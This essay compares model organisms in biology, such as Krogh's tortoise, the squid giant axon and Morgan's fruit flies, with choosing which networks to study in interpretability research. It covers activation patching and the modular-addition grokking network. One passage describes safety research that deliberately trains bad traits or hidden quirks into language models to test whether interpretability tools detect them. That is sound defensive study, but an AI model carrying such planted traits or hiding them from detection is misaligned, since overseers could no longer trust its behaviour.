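# Model systems in biology as a guide to choosing what to study in interpretability

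## What a model system is and what interpretability researchers must choose

A model system is an organism, a piece of tissue or a neural network that researchers study in order to learn about something beyond it, called the target system. When Marcello Malpighi examined the lungs of frogs in the late 1600s, he also wanted to understand the lungs of mammals, which have a more complicated structure. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs, use model systems too. The networks that people most want to understand are enormous, and their owners keep many of them closed, so researchers usually study smaller or more open networks and hope that the findings also apply to the target. Biologists have argued for a century about how to choose model systems.

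### Neurons, networks and activations

A neuron, or nerve cell, signals electrically. It has a voltage across its outer membrane, and when input from other cells pushes that voltage far enough, the voltage swings sharply and then recovers. This swing, called an action potential or spike, travels along the axon, the cell's long fibre. At the far end, it usually triggers the release of a small amount of a chemical at a synapse, the junction with the next cell, which makes that cell more or less likely to spike.

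Artificial neural networks are named after biological ones and loosely modelled on them. An artificial network is a long calculation in which layers of simple units combine the input numbers and pass the results on until the last layer produces the output. The network's parameters, or weights, determine how strongly one unit affects another. A training program sets the weights by comparing the network's output with the desired output on a great many examples and adjusting them a little each time to reduce the error. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

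Those mechanisms can be surprising. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. Researchers worked out only in retrospect that the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. A small network like this, trained on an artificial task so that researchers can analyse its workings, is called a toy model.

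A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes an interpretability tool for non-experts, reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer revises that list using the lists for earlier tokens but not later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then adds one token to the text and repeats the calculation to get the next.

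A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from an input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. In the usual comparison with the brain, a weight roughly corresponds to the strength of a synapse and an activation to a neuron's firing rate.

### Finding a circuit by altering activations

Looking at activations shows what information a network holds at some point in its calculation. It does not show whether the network goes on to use that information. To find out, researchers change an activation and watch the output. The standard experiment, activation patching, takes three runs, which Lincroft and colleagues explain with two landmarks:

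1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and continues with "Paris". The researcher saves the activations.
2. The model reads "The Colosseum is in" and continues with "Rome".
3. The model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token the researcher overwrites its activations with those saved from the first run.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the overwritten activations held enough information to distinguish the two landmarks. If it stays at "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else, and the researcher tries other layers or tokens to map where it is.

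An example in *PatchLens* shows what altering a model's internal state can add to reading it. The logit lens translates an intermediate state into the tokens closest to it. Applied to the word "Tower" at layer 20, it ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. But when *PatchLens* moved that state into the Colosseum run, the model's prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

The second prompt can be the first with part of it replaced by noise. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a sequence of tokens that makes a model switch from English to French. The experimenters replaced the trigger with controlled noise, which made the model revert to English. They then restored saved activations one component at a time to see which components brought back the French.

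Researchers usually put a number on the result. Let *m* measure the behaviour, for instance the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The effect of a patch is then

(*m* in the patched run − *m* in the Colosseum run) / (*m* in the Eiffel Tower run − *m* in the Colosseum run).

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that values can also fall outside this range, because a patch can overshoot or push the model the wrong way.

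A circuit is the set of parts in a network, with the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. One successful patch is not enough to establish a circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* asks for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, disabling the parts (ablation) destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used in the search. These results concern a single network. Whether a different network contains the same circuit is a question of transfer, which means that a finding from one system holds in another that was not used to obtain it.

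### A network and a behaviour

Every project of this kind begins with two choices, a network to study and a behaviour to explain. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes an experiment on OLMo-2-13B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and inspect its parameters. The behaviour is filling in the subject of a sentence. After reading that the linguist will see the student, the model has to complete "the student will be seen by the" with "linguist". Patching showed that the activations that mattered were at the subject in the early layers and at the final token in the late layers.

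*The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which tests ways of evaluating interpretability research, lists other behaviours that researchers have studied, including working out who receives something in a sentence, choosing a year later than the one just mentioned, completing an acronym, and predicting a function's argument names in a Python program's documentation. These tasks suit patching well because they are narrow and have short answers that are easy to check.

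Tractability, the ease with which a researcher can keep, measure, alter and analyse a system, affects the choice of behaviour as much as the choice of network. Before building their tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop with thirteen philosophy graduate students, one of whom wanted to study rhyme with a "roses are red" verse. The model continued the first version with a more frequent word that did not rhyme, so the student had to rewrite the prompt to get a rhyme to study. *The Story is Not the Science* also sets open-ended problems, such as how a model detects sarcasm or why it often fails to write a specified number of words. These problems are closer to what users notice, but it is much less obvious which activation to patch or which token to score.

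### Scope, target and two kinds of organism

Saying that a frog is a model for mammals combines two claims, which the philosophers of science Ankeny and Leonelli separate in *What's so special about model organisms?* (2011). The representational target is the phenomenon researchers use the organism to study, here respiration. The representational scope is the range of other organisms they take the results to apply to, here mammals. Scope can be as narrow as one species, often our own, or as wide as all living things. Ankeny and Leonelli say it rests on "a sort of promissory note", because the evidence needed to justify a claim of scope often has to come from outside the project.

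The two uses of "target" are easy to confuse. A target system is a thing, such as a mammal or a large commercial language model, while a representational target is a property or process. In the OLMo experiment, the representational target might be how a network keeps track of who did what to whom. The scope might be other language models of similar design or only OLMo, and patching one network cannot show which.

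Ankeny and Leonelli use the term "model organism" only for species that a research community has standardised and supported with shared stocks, data and methods, expecting them to stand for many others. The US National Institutes of Health eventually listed thirteen, including the mouse, the zebrafish, the fruit fly, a nematode worm, baker's yeast and thale cress, a small weed. In their later book, *Model Organisms* (2020), Ankeny and Leonelli trace the expectation to evolution: related species share genes and patterns of development, so a finding in one has some chance of holding in another. They add that each extrapolation still needs its own evidence.

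A Krogh organism comes with no such expectation. It is named after the physiologist August Krogh, who said in a 1929 lecture that many problems can be studied most conveniently in some particular animal. *'Extreme' organisms and the problem of generalization* (Green, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) applies the term to organisms that researchers pick because one feature makes one problem easy to study. For example, all mammalian kidneys use a structure called the loop of Henle to recover water. Australian hopping mice, which live in the desert, have extraordinarily long loops and very concentrated urine, which makes the link between the loop and saving water easy to see. Researchers seldom standardise such animals or build databases around them. The findings may apply to several other species or only to the hopping mouse, and working out which is part of the research.

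Definitions of "model organism" vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) uses the term for anything that has a modelling relation to something else, and it reports a dispute over whether organisms represent anything. Levy and Currie, for example, hold that a laboratory animal is a specimen from a larger population, and that background knowledge, such as knowledge of shared ancestry, justifies conclusions about other animals. If they are right, anyone who applies the term to neural networks has to explain what takes the place of shared ancestry.

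The encyclopedia also discusses using networks as stand-ins for animal and human minds. Hardalupas argues that networks in that role are more like Krogh organisms, because there is no principled way to decide which creatures the results should apply to. In interpretability, the target system is another network, so the objection does not apply in its current form.

### Three things AI researchers call a model organism

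AI researchers have adopted the phrase "model organism" for three different things. The first, which is closest to the biologist's meaning, is an ordinarily trained model that people study in depth to learn about other models. Google's open-weight Gemma family is a good example, since its models went through normal training and researchers can study them with Gemma Scope, a public set of interpretability tools.

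The phrase can also refer to a model that has missed part of its training. The biological counterpart is the knockout, an animal that lacks one gene. If mice without the gene are white instead of brown, the gene probably has something to do with pigment. Researchers can make the same kind of inference from "helpful-only" language models, which skip the training meant to make a model honest and harmless, and from Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1930.

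In safety research, "model organism" often means a model that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait, much as breeders keep strains of mice that develop tumours. It is always uncertain whether the mice have the human disease or only similar symptoms, and the same uncertainty applies to these models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They produced each quirk with seven training methods, adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often, and then tested whether interpretability techniques could detect it. Success varied greatly with the training method, so a technique's score on such a model partly reflects how the model was trained.

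Planting a trait in a model can also leave other traces in its output. In one group of models that Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examines, about 15% of 18,584 completions mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents.

Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* sorts the field differently, by purpose. Worst-case models make a safety technique's job as hard as possible, natural models show how a failure could arise in realistic training, and constructed models have a feared property that someone trained into them. Ward's "natural" class includes models whose training researchers have altered, so it is not the same as the class of ordinarily trained models like Gemma.

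From here on, when applied to networks, "model organism" means an ordinarily trained model that many researchers study in depth and expect to represent others. Researchers have not yet settled which network, if any, should play the role in interpretability that the fruit fly plays in biology.

### Three views on how to choose

Some biologists choose whichever system makes the mechanism easiest to study, and find out afterwards how widely the result holds. Others think a field learns more when many laboratories work on the same few organisms, because they can then share stocks and build on one another's methods and results. Critics of both approaches argue that convenient preparations, meaning animals or parts of animals set up for a particular measurement, have misled neuroscience. They think researchers should start from the system and behaviour they want to explain, even when that makes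 the work harder.

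## The case for choosing by access, from Krogh to the squid giant axon

A mechanism has to be found before anyone can test how widely it applies. This is the main argument for choosing a system by access, meaning how easily an experimenter can study the process in question. If the decisive measurement is impossible in a typical animal, studying that animal produces nothing to generalise. An unusual animal that allows the measurement gives a definite result that other researchers can look for elsewhere. Its unusual features may limit how far the result applies, but later experiments can settle that, and they are much easier to design once the mechanism is known.

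### Krogh's tortoise

Krogh (1929) gave the best-known statement of this view, that many problems have some animal on which they are easiest to study, in *The Progress of Physiology*, the opening address at an international congress in Boston. His example came from his teacher, Christian Bohr, who wanted to measure the gas exchange of each lung separately. Bohr used a kind of tortoise whose windpipe divides unusually high in the neck, where he could reach both branches. Krogh suspected that many more animals would suit particular problems just as well, but physiologists had never heard of most of them and would have to ask zoologists.

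Green and colleagues recount how experiments on tortoises and frogs allowed August and Marie Krogh to show that gases cross the lung by diffusion alone, without active pumping. The tortoise's windpipe is peculiar, but gases cross the lung the same way in other vertebrates.

The French physiologist Claude Bernard had made much the same point in 1865, in his *Introduction to the Study of Experimental Medicine*. He wrote that a lucky choice of animal, an instrument built in a certain way, or one reagent used instead of another is often enough to solve very general questions. It makes sense to list the animal with the instruments and reagents, since the experimenter uses all three to make something measurable. Bernard also disagreed with critics who thought experiments on a dog or a frog could be conclusive only for dogs and frogs.

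### A rule of thumb that depends on comparison

Green and colleagues treat Krogh's principle as a rule of thumb about where to look first. On their reading, it implies nothing about how far the answer extends. They think some biologists have misread it by assuming that an answer found in the ideal animal for a problem will hold for the rest.

In Krogh's day, some physiologists, including Carl Ludwig, thought they could learn about human bodies only by studying humans and their close relatives. Others, who called their subject general physiology, expected to find principles in simple organisms that held throughout nature with minor modifications. Krogh accepted neither position. In the Boston lecture, he predicted that physiologists would soon understand the mammalian kidney, but said they would solve the general problem of excretion only by studying excretory organs wherever they occur.

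Krogh's own research followed this advice. To find out how freshwater animals take up chloride from water that contains very little, he first tried frogs, crabs and eels, with unclear results. He then came across evidence from a botanist that plant roots concentrate salts, and from Henri Koch, a young Belgian researcher, that crab gills and insects do something similar. Koch joined him in Copenhagen, and together they demonstrated the mechanism in insect larvae, which were convenient to study. Krogh later showed by comparison that it operates only in animals that are short of salt, which explained some of the earlier confusion.

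Comparison can also show that a convenient animal works differently from humans. Ball pythons go for months without food, and in that time their intestines shrink to a third of their full size, then regrow very quickly after a meal. Human patients often have digestive trouble after a long period of intravenous feeding, so researchers hoped that the snake's method might suggest a treatment. But while mammals rebuild the intestine by making new cells, pythons turned out to inflate the cells they already have by moving droplets of fat, which seems to be unique to snakes.

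Green and colleagues do not count the python as a failure of Krogh's principle, because the work uncovered a new mechanism and taught biologists something about reptiles. But if any discovery counts as a success, the principle cannot help anyone recognise a bad choice, and the python was a bad choice for a doctor looking for a treatment. Green and colleagues quote a stricter rule from the biologist Jessica Bolker, who says researchers should be reasonably certain that whatever makes the phenomenon easy to study is not so peculiar that it prevents generalisation. Green and colleagues reply that nobody can establish the scope of a result in advance. That is true, but a researcher can still ask beforehand whether the convenient feature is likely to be part of the mechanism. The height at which a windpipe divides has no obvious bearing on how gas crosses the wall of a lung. The python's extreme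 regrowth, however, was what the researchers wanted to explain, so they had more reason to expect an unusual mechanism behind it.

### From a suspected blood vessel to a preparation

The best-known example of choosing by access is the giant axon of the squid. A squid escapes by contracting its mantle, the muscular wall of its body, and shooting out a jet of water. The axons that trigger the contraction are extremely wide, which lowers their internal resistance and lets impulses travel faster. In *Jet propulsion*, Raina, Cornish and Mani (2026) put the width at half a millimetre, compared with less than 20 micrometres for a typical mammalian axon.

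John Zachary Young, a British zoologist, identified the squid's giant axons while looking for something else. He was working on octopuses in Naples in 1930 when he noticed an odd structure in the mantle of one species. According to a history from the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, he looked for the same structure in a squid and instead found long tubes, which he first took for blood vessels. But they contained no blood cells, and the mantle contracted when he stimulated them electrically. Leonard Williams, an American anatomist, had described the giant axon in 1909, but he died three years later and his description was forgotten.

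Young went to Woods Hole in the summer of 1936 to prove that the tubes were nerve fibres. The physiologist Richard Keynes recounts that several attempts to record spikes from single fibres failed. Then Young and Keffer Hartline applied sodium citrate to one end of a fibre and picked up a rhythmic discharge at the other. Krogh had expected roughly this pattern, in which a zoologist finds a suitable animal and physiologists use it.

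### Recording from inside the axon

At the time, most physiologists accepted Julius Bernstein's theory of the spike. The inside of a resting nerve fibre is electrically negative compared with the outside. Bernstein proposed that during a spike the membrane briefly lets all ions through, so the voltage across it should fall to about zero and then recover. Alan Hodgkin, a Cambridge physiologist, had seen hints in crab and lobster fibres that the voltage went past zero, but he had recorded them with electrodes outside the fibre, which could not show whether it did.

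The squid axon was wide enough to hold an electrode inside. In the summer of 1939, at the marine laboratory in Plymouth, Hodgkin and a student, Andrew Huxley, slid a glass tube filled with salt solution along the inside of an axon. The tube was a tenth of a millimetre across, about a fifth as wide as the squid axon but five times as wide as a large mammalian one. Kenneth Cole and Howard Curtis did much the same at Woods Hole that summer. Huxley (2002) recalled that the inside of the Plymouth axons was at about −45 millivolts at rest and reached about +40 at the peak of the spike. The voltage had reversed rather than just falling to zero, which Bernstein's theory could not explain.

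Hodgkin and Huxley could not explain it either. In 1945 they published four possible explanations, all wrong. They then considered whether the membrane becomes permeable specifically to sodium. Sodium is more concentrated outside the axon, so it would flow in, carrying its positive charge, until the inside was positive enough to hold it back, at perhaps +60 millivolts. In 1947 Hodgkin and Bernard Katz confirmed on squid axons that sodium was responsible.

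### How the voltage clamp separated two currents

A recording of a spike does not show how the membrane produces it, because the voltage alters the membrane's permeability, which changes the flow of ions, which alters the voltage again. A voltage clamp interrupts this loop. The experimenter picks a voltage, and whenever the membrane's voltage differs from it, an electronic circuit immediately passes enough current through the membrane to cancel the difference. That current is equal and opposite to the one the ions carry, so measuring it gives the ionic current at the chosen voltage.

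The clamp also depended on the axon's width, which left room for a long electrode inside the fibre. The electrode holds a whole stretch of membrane at one voltage, so the experimenter does not have to separate events that differ from point to point. George Marmont, in Cole's laboratory, began developing the feedback system just after the war. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* (2024) reports that Cole and Marmont's first recordings had a delay at the start of the current, which Hodgkin noticed on a visit in 1948 and attributed to slow electronics. Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz built their own clamp and used it at Plymouth that summer.

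If the clamp suddenly makes the inside of the axon more positive and holds it there, current flows briefly inward and then outward. In *Currents carried by sodium and potassium ions through the membrane*, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) changed the fluid around the axon to work out which ions carried each part. They mixed sea water in varying proportions with a version in which choline, a larger positive ion, replaced the sodium, and repeated the same voltage steps. Lowering the sodium outside changes the sodium current but should leave the potassium current as it was, so they could calculate both currents by comparing the two sets of records. When the outside sodium was low enough, the early current flowed outward instead of inward but followed the same time course. This was good evidence that the permeability depended on the voltage and not on the current.

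### The membrane equation

Hodgkin and Huxley put the results into mathematical form in the last paper of the series, *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction* (1952). Its central equation is

I = C dV/dt + gK n⁴ (V − VK) + gNa m³h (V − VNa) + gL (V − VL)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | total current through one square centimetre of membrane, with inward current positive |
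| C | capacitance of the membrane, the charge it stores per unit of voltage, for the same area |
| V | membrane voltage minus its resting value; by the convention of 1952, V is negative during the rise of a spike |
| t | time |
| gK, gNa | constants: the greatest possible conductance of the membrane to potassium and to sodium |
| gL | constant: the conductance for a small leak of chloride and other ions |
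| VK, VNa, VL | the values of V at which the potassium, sodium and leak currents are zero |
| n, m, h | numbers between 0 and 1 that vary with voltage and time and set how much of the greatest conductance is available |

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and it is zero under a voltage clamp, where V is constant. Each other term is a conductance multiplied by a driving force, which is the difference between V and the voltage at which that ion would stop flowing.

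The potassium variable n follows the equation dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, where α and β are rates that depend only on the voltage at that instant. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested picturing n as the proportion of particles in the membrane that are in the right position, with α the rate at which the others move in and β the rate at which they move out. If potassium can cross only where four particles are all in position, it can cross at a proportion n⁴ of the sites. For sodium, three particles must be in position, which gives m³, and a fourth must not be blocking the way, which gives h. When the voltage rises, m increases quickly and h falls more slowly, so sodium flows in briefly. Potassium flows out after a delay and restores the resting voltage.

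Hodgkin and Huxley chose the powers because they fitted the records. Potassium conductance rises with a lag but falls without one, and a fourth power reproduces this. They admitted that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

### What the equation predicted

All the constants came from clamped axons, in which there are no spikes. Hodgkin and Huxley then applied the same equations, without adjustment, to an unclamped axon, and they produced a spike of about the right size, shape and duration. They found the speed of a spike travelling along the fibre by trial and error, since the calculated voltage went towards infinity in one direction if the guess was too low and in the other if it was too high. The speed that worked was 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed in the same fibre was 21.2. The equations also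 reproduced the short period after a spike when the axon will not respond again, and the spike that sometimes follows when an inward current is switched off. They overestimated the exchange of potassium during a spike.

This test makes the squid a strong argument for access, because a good match to the spike alone would have proved little. Between 1946 and 1948 Huxley had computed a series of spikes on a hand-operated calculating machine from guesses about how ions cross the membrane, and several looked roughly right. One, which he and Hodgkin published in 1949 after their first clamp experiments, imitated a real spike well but assumed that fat-soluble carrier molecules took the ions across. Such carriers would be charged, so a change in voltage would move them and produce an outward current before the inward one. The later clamp records showed no such current of the necessary size, and Hodgkin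 and Huxley gave up that mechanism. Huxley later concluded that a theory's success in simulating plausible results is not evidence that the theory is correct.

Hodgkin and Huxley also used the clamp records to infer what the membrane contained. Sodium conductance increased by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, for every 4 millivolts. If the conductance depended on a single elementary charge moving across the membrane, that increase would take about 25 millivolts. So about six charges, carried by one particle or shared among several, had to move when the voltage changed. This movement should have produced a small current of its own, but they could not detect one. They concluded that the particles must be sparse and that many sodium ions must cross at each active spot.

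This is a fair description of an ion channel, a protein pore that opens and closes with voltage, years before anyone could observe one. According to Keynes, two groups first recorded the small current from the moving charges in 1974, in squid axons, and a Japanese team cloned the gene for the electric eel's sodium channel in 1984. But the prediction was less complete than it can seem in hindsight. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (2025) stresses that the 1952 papers never mention ion channels and leave open what structures were involved. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that quite different equations would probably have fitted equally well. They did consider it established that fairly simple changes in permeability, driven by voltage, were enough to explain the spike.

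They were just as careful about scope, writing that the equations in their present form applied only to the isolated giant axon of the squid. But changing the concentrations of sodium and potassium had similar effects in many other excitable tissues, which suggested that the basic mechanism might be the same, with different values for at least some of the constants. The width that made the axon useful is an adaptation for escaping quickly, and there was no strong reason to think that a wide axon's membrane worked on a different principle, so the axon was a good choice by the test that Bolker's rule suggests.

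### A transformer that adds modulo 113

Researchers who study neural networks have a different access problem. If they have a copy of a network, they can read its every weight and activation, while no physiologist can measure a nerve cell that completely. But they usually cannot tell what the numbers mean, so for them an accessible system is one whose numbers they can interpret.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, chose a toy model for this reason. The task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network was a small transformer, the design on which language models are based. Its single layer consisted of 512 neurons and an attention step, which moves information between tokens. The network read the two numbers and an equals sign, then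 scored each of the 113 possible answers.

Only 12,769 pairs of numbers are possible, and the experimenters trained the network on 30% of them. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but nearly all the others wrongly, so it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking, and Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside the network.

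They found that the trained network adds by rotating around circles:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine.
2. The attention step and the neurons combine the two angles using the identities cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
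3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*). This has its maximum value, 1, when *c* is the right answer.
4. The network does this at five frequencies, *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results.

There is no need to subtract 113 on the circle, because moving 113 steps brings the angle back to where it began, so 100 + 30 = 130 ends up at the same point as 17. Using a single frequency would be risky because, at *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong one about 1.4.

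### How they established it

The first clue was that the activations rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. A Fourier transform showed that the weights that encode the input numbers used only six frequencies significantly, and later parts of the network used only five of those. The weights that turn neurons into scores also consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues measured what those weights picked up from the neurons and found the cosine and sine of the combined angle, which accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula with one frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

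The experimenters also intervened to check that the network relied on this pattern. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five reduced the error by 70%. When the experimenters replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, accuracy did not change. When they deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than random guessing. Few claims about circuits are supported by so many kinds of evidence, and here the experimenters could check every possible input.

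Knowing the algorithm also let them see what happened during training. They took copies of the network saved at different stages and removed the five frequencies from each copy's scores. In the early copies, this made little difference to performance on the pairs the network had memorised. From about pass 1,400 it hurt performance more and more, which meant that the network was increasingly using the circle method even for these pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until after pass 9,400, although most of the circuit had been in place for thousands of passes by then. Accuracy then improved suddenly when weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, removed what remained of the memorised solution.

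### Why a toy task exposed the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues had advantages that they would not have had with a language model. They could run every input and lay out each neuron's activations in a complete 113-by-113 table. The network used a single circuit to do a single task. They had also left out LayerNorm, a rescaling step found in most transformers that makes the arithmetic harder to follow. Most importantly, Fourier analysis suits arithmetic in which numbers wrap round, so they had a mathematical tool for studying the regular pattern once it appeared, whereas no comparable tool exists for something like sarcasm.

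The comparison with the squid is weakest on that last advantage. The squid's axon is accessible because of its width, which has little to do with how its membrane works. The task that makes the modular addition network accessible also largely determines its algorithm, so there is no general reason to expect a network that predicts text to put words on circles of 113 steps. The finding that a circuit can form gradually during training, before behaviour changes, is more likely to carry over, and perhaps so is the way of checking an explanation. Nanda and colleagues called the work a proof of concept, and acknowledged that the analysis had taken a great deal of manual effort and that their measures of progress were specific to small networks on this one task.

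### What became of the modular addition network

Other researchers have since studied this network roughly as Krogh recommended studying excretory organs, by varying one thing at a time to see what stays the same. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical operations, for which ordinary Fourier transforms no longer work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a common description of the many networks that now exist, which differ in their details. Simple networks without attention use far more frequencies than transformers do, and different training settings can produce a different algorithm.

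The trigonometry also appears in a different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The model receives pictures that stand for two numbers and must produce the picture for their sum. It also groks, and in the simplest version of the task, where each number has only one picture, it too uses the identities for adding angles. This is better evidence of generality than another transformer would have been, because the inputs, outputs and design are all different, although the arithmetic is the same.

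*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that transformers learn to multiply modulo a prime number by turning multiplication into addition. Earlier studies had found a jumble of all frequencies inside these networks and concluded that they used some less interpretable method, so the mechanism seemed not to carry over to multiplication. The paper traces the jumble to the tool those studies used. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents, which are called discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. With a version of the Fourier transform that follows the exponents instead of the numbers themselves, only a few frequencies remain, and the neurons fall into groups by frequency. Anyone who compares two systems with a method developed on the first can likewise see a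 difference in mechanism where there is none.

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) also uses the known algorithm, the circular solution, to guide network design. It changes the network to make other solutions harder to reach, aiming to skip the long period of memorisation and generalise early. One change restricts the geometry of the activations, and another forces the network to treat *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* alike. The experiments cover multiplication modulo 113 as well as addition, since the numbers from 1 to 112 also form a cycle under multiplication.

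## The case for one shared organism, from fruit flies and worms to open models

The modular addition network was useful to other researchers because they could train the same network on the same task, check the result, vary it and reuse the method. Supporters of shared organisms want whole fields to work this way, with many laboratories studying one system and exchanging stocks, data and tools.

Studying species that few others work on is slow. Dietrich, Ankeny and colleagues (2020), in *How to choose your research organism*, quote Stefania Castagnetti, a biologist who works on such species. For each new one she has to find out when it breeds, how to obtain mature eggs and even how to mount an embryo for filming. Results from different species are also hard to combine. If two laboratories study different animals and their results disagree, the cause could be the animals or the experiments.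 When both use the same strain, one can repeat the other's work and then build on it. On this view an organism becomes more valuable with every study, so a field may do well to stay with one that is not ideal for any single problem.

### A fly for student projects

Thomas Hunt Morgan, a biologist at Columbia University, made the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* the first organism of this kind. Flies bred easily in half-pint milk bottles with bananas for food, and produced a new generation every 10 to 14 days. *Developmental genetics with model organisms* gives the usual account, that Morgan chose the fly because these traits suited the study of heredity. The historian Robert Kohler (1999), in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, agrees that the advantages were real but argues that they were not Morgan's reason.

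Flies had been in laboratories for about a decade by then. Charles Woodworth, an entomologist at Harvard, was the first to breed them, though *The secret lives of Drosophila flies* notes that his reasons are unclear. He recommended them to William Castle, who used them to study inbreeding. Castle's work interested another entomologist, Frank Lutz, who introduced the fly to Morgan. According to a review titled *Drosophila melanogaster*, Morgan wanted something cheaper than mice that would fit in a very small laboratory. Kohler thinks flies first came indoors mainly for student projects. They were plentiful in autumn, stayed active through the winter and were easy to replace when a beginner killed them. For the same reason, they had little standing as research animals.

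Morgan was using flies to study evolution. The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries had proposed that species pass through periods in which they mutate freely, and Morgan hoped that intense selection would push his flies into such a period. After about two years he had no results, and in January 1910 he complained bitterly to a colleague. Mutants began to appear over the next few months.

Kohler attributes the timing to the number of flies. Visible mutations turn up in perhaps a few flies per hundred thousand, so an experiment with a few hundred will almost never produce one. Morgan's selection experiment was large enough, and some of his next experiments, on inheritance, required more than a hundred thousand flies. Castle's experiments were probably large enough too, but he only wanted to know whether inbred flies could still reproduce, so he saved time by counting pupae and inspected few adults.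 Nobody comparing laboratory animals in 1905 could have listed the fly's greatest advantage for genetics, its supply of mutants, because people could see it only by breeding flies in bulk and looking at them closely.

### White eyes and the first gene map

In March 1910, Morgan found a mutant fly with a dark patch where the wing joins the body. *speck, First Identified in Drosophila melanogaster in 1910* reports that he put it aside the next month, when a male with white eyes appeared among the normal red-eyed flies.

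*What colour are your eyes?* describes how Thomas Hunt Morgan crossed a white-eyed male fruit fly with red-eyed females. All the offspring had red eyes. When he bred these offspring with one another, about a quarter of the next generation had white eyes, and all of those were male.

This makes sense if the gene is on the X chromosome, of which females have two and males have one. The white-eyed male passes his X to all his daughters, but each also has an X from her red-eyed mother, which keeps her eyes red. Each daughter passes the white version to half of her sons, a quarter of all her offspring, and they have no second X to mask it. Kohler writes that this result forced Morgan to accept that genes have physical places on particular chromosomes, which he had been reluctant to believe.

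A dozen or so more mutants followed within months, and Morgan gave up nearly everything else to work on them. In May 1912 two of his students, Alfred Sturtevant and Calvin Bridges, began to map the genes. When an egg forms, the two chromosomes of a pair can swap matching segments. The further apart two genes are, the more likely a swap is to separate them. The students therefore used the percentage of offspring in which two traits were separated to measure the distance between their genes.

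Sturtevant published the first genetic map in 1913. White eyes and vermilion eyes separated in about 30% of offspring, vermilion eyes and miniature wings in about 3%, and white eyes and miniature wings in about 34%. The two smaller percentages add up to roughly the largest, so the three genes lie along a line with vermilion between the other two.

### How mutants and exchange fed each other

Before mapping, Morgan's group had sorted mutants by the part of the body they affected and written a kind of formula for each. Every new mutant meant revising the old formulas, whereas a new mutant could simply be added to a map. To place it, the group had to cross and count large numbers of flies, because map distances are statistical and become more precise with more flies. These crosses produced more mutants to map. Kohler compares the fly in these experiments to a breeder reactor, which produces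 more nuclear fuel than it consumes.

Morgan had more work on his fly mutants than he could keep up with, so in 1911 and 1912 he offered some to biology teachers at small colleges, who could earn a doctorate by doing part of the work. This arrangement grew into a regular exchange between laboratories, and Kohler reconstructs its unwritten rules from letters that accompanied the tubes of flies. Anyone who received stocks had to supply them in turn and tell the donor what experiments they were for. Researchers could claim a problem for a while, but the flies belonged to everyone. Morgan did not think sharing them was especially virtuous, since "Drosophila is like the air we breathe— there is enough for all".

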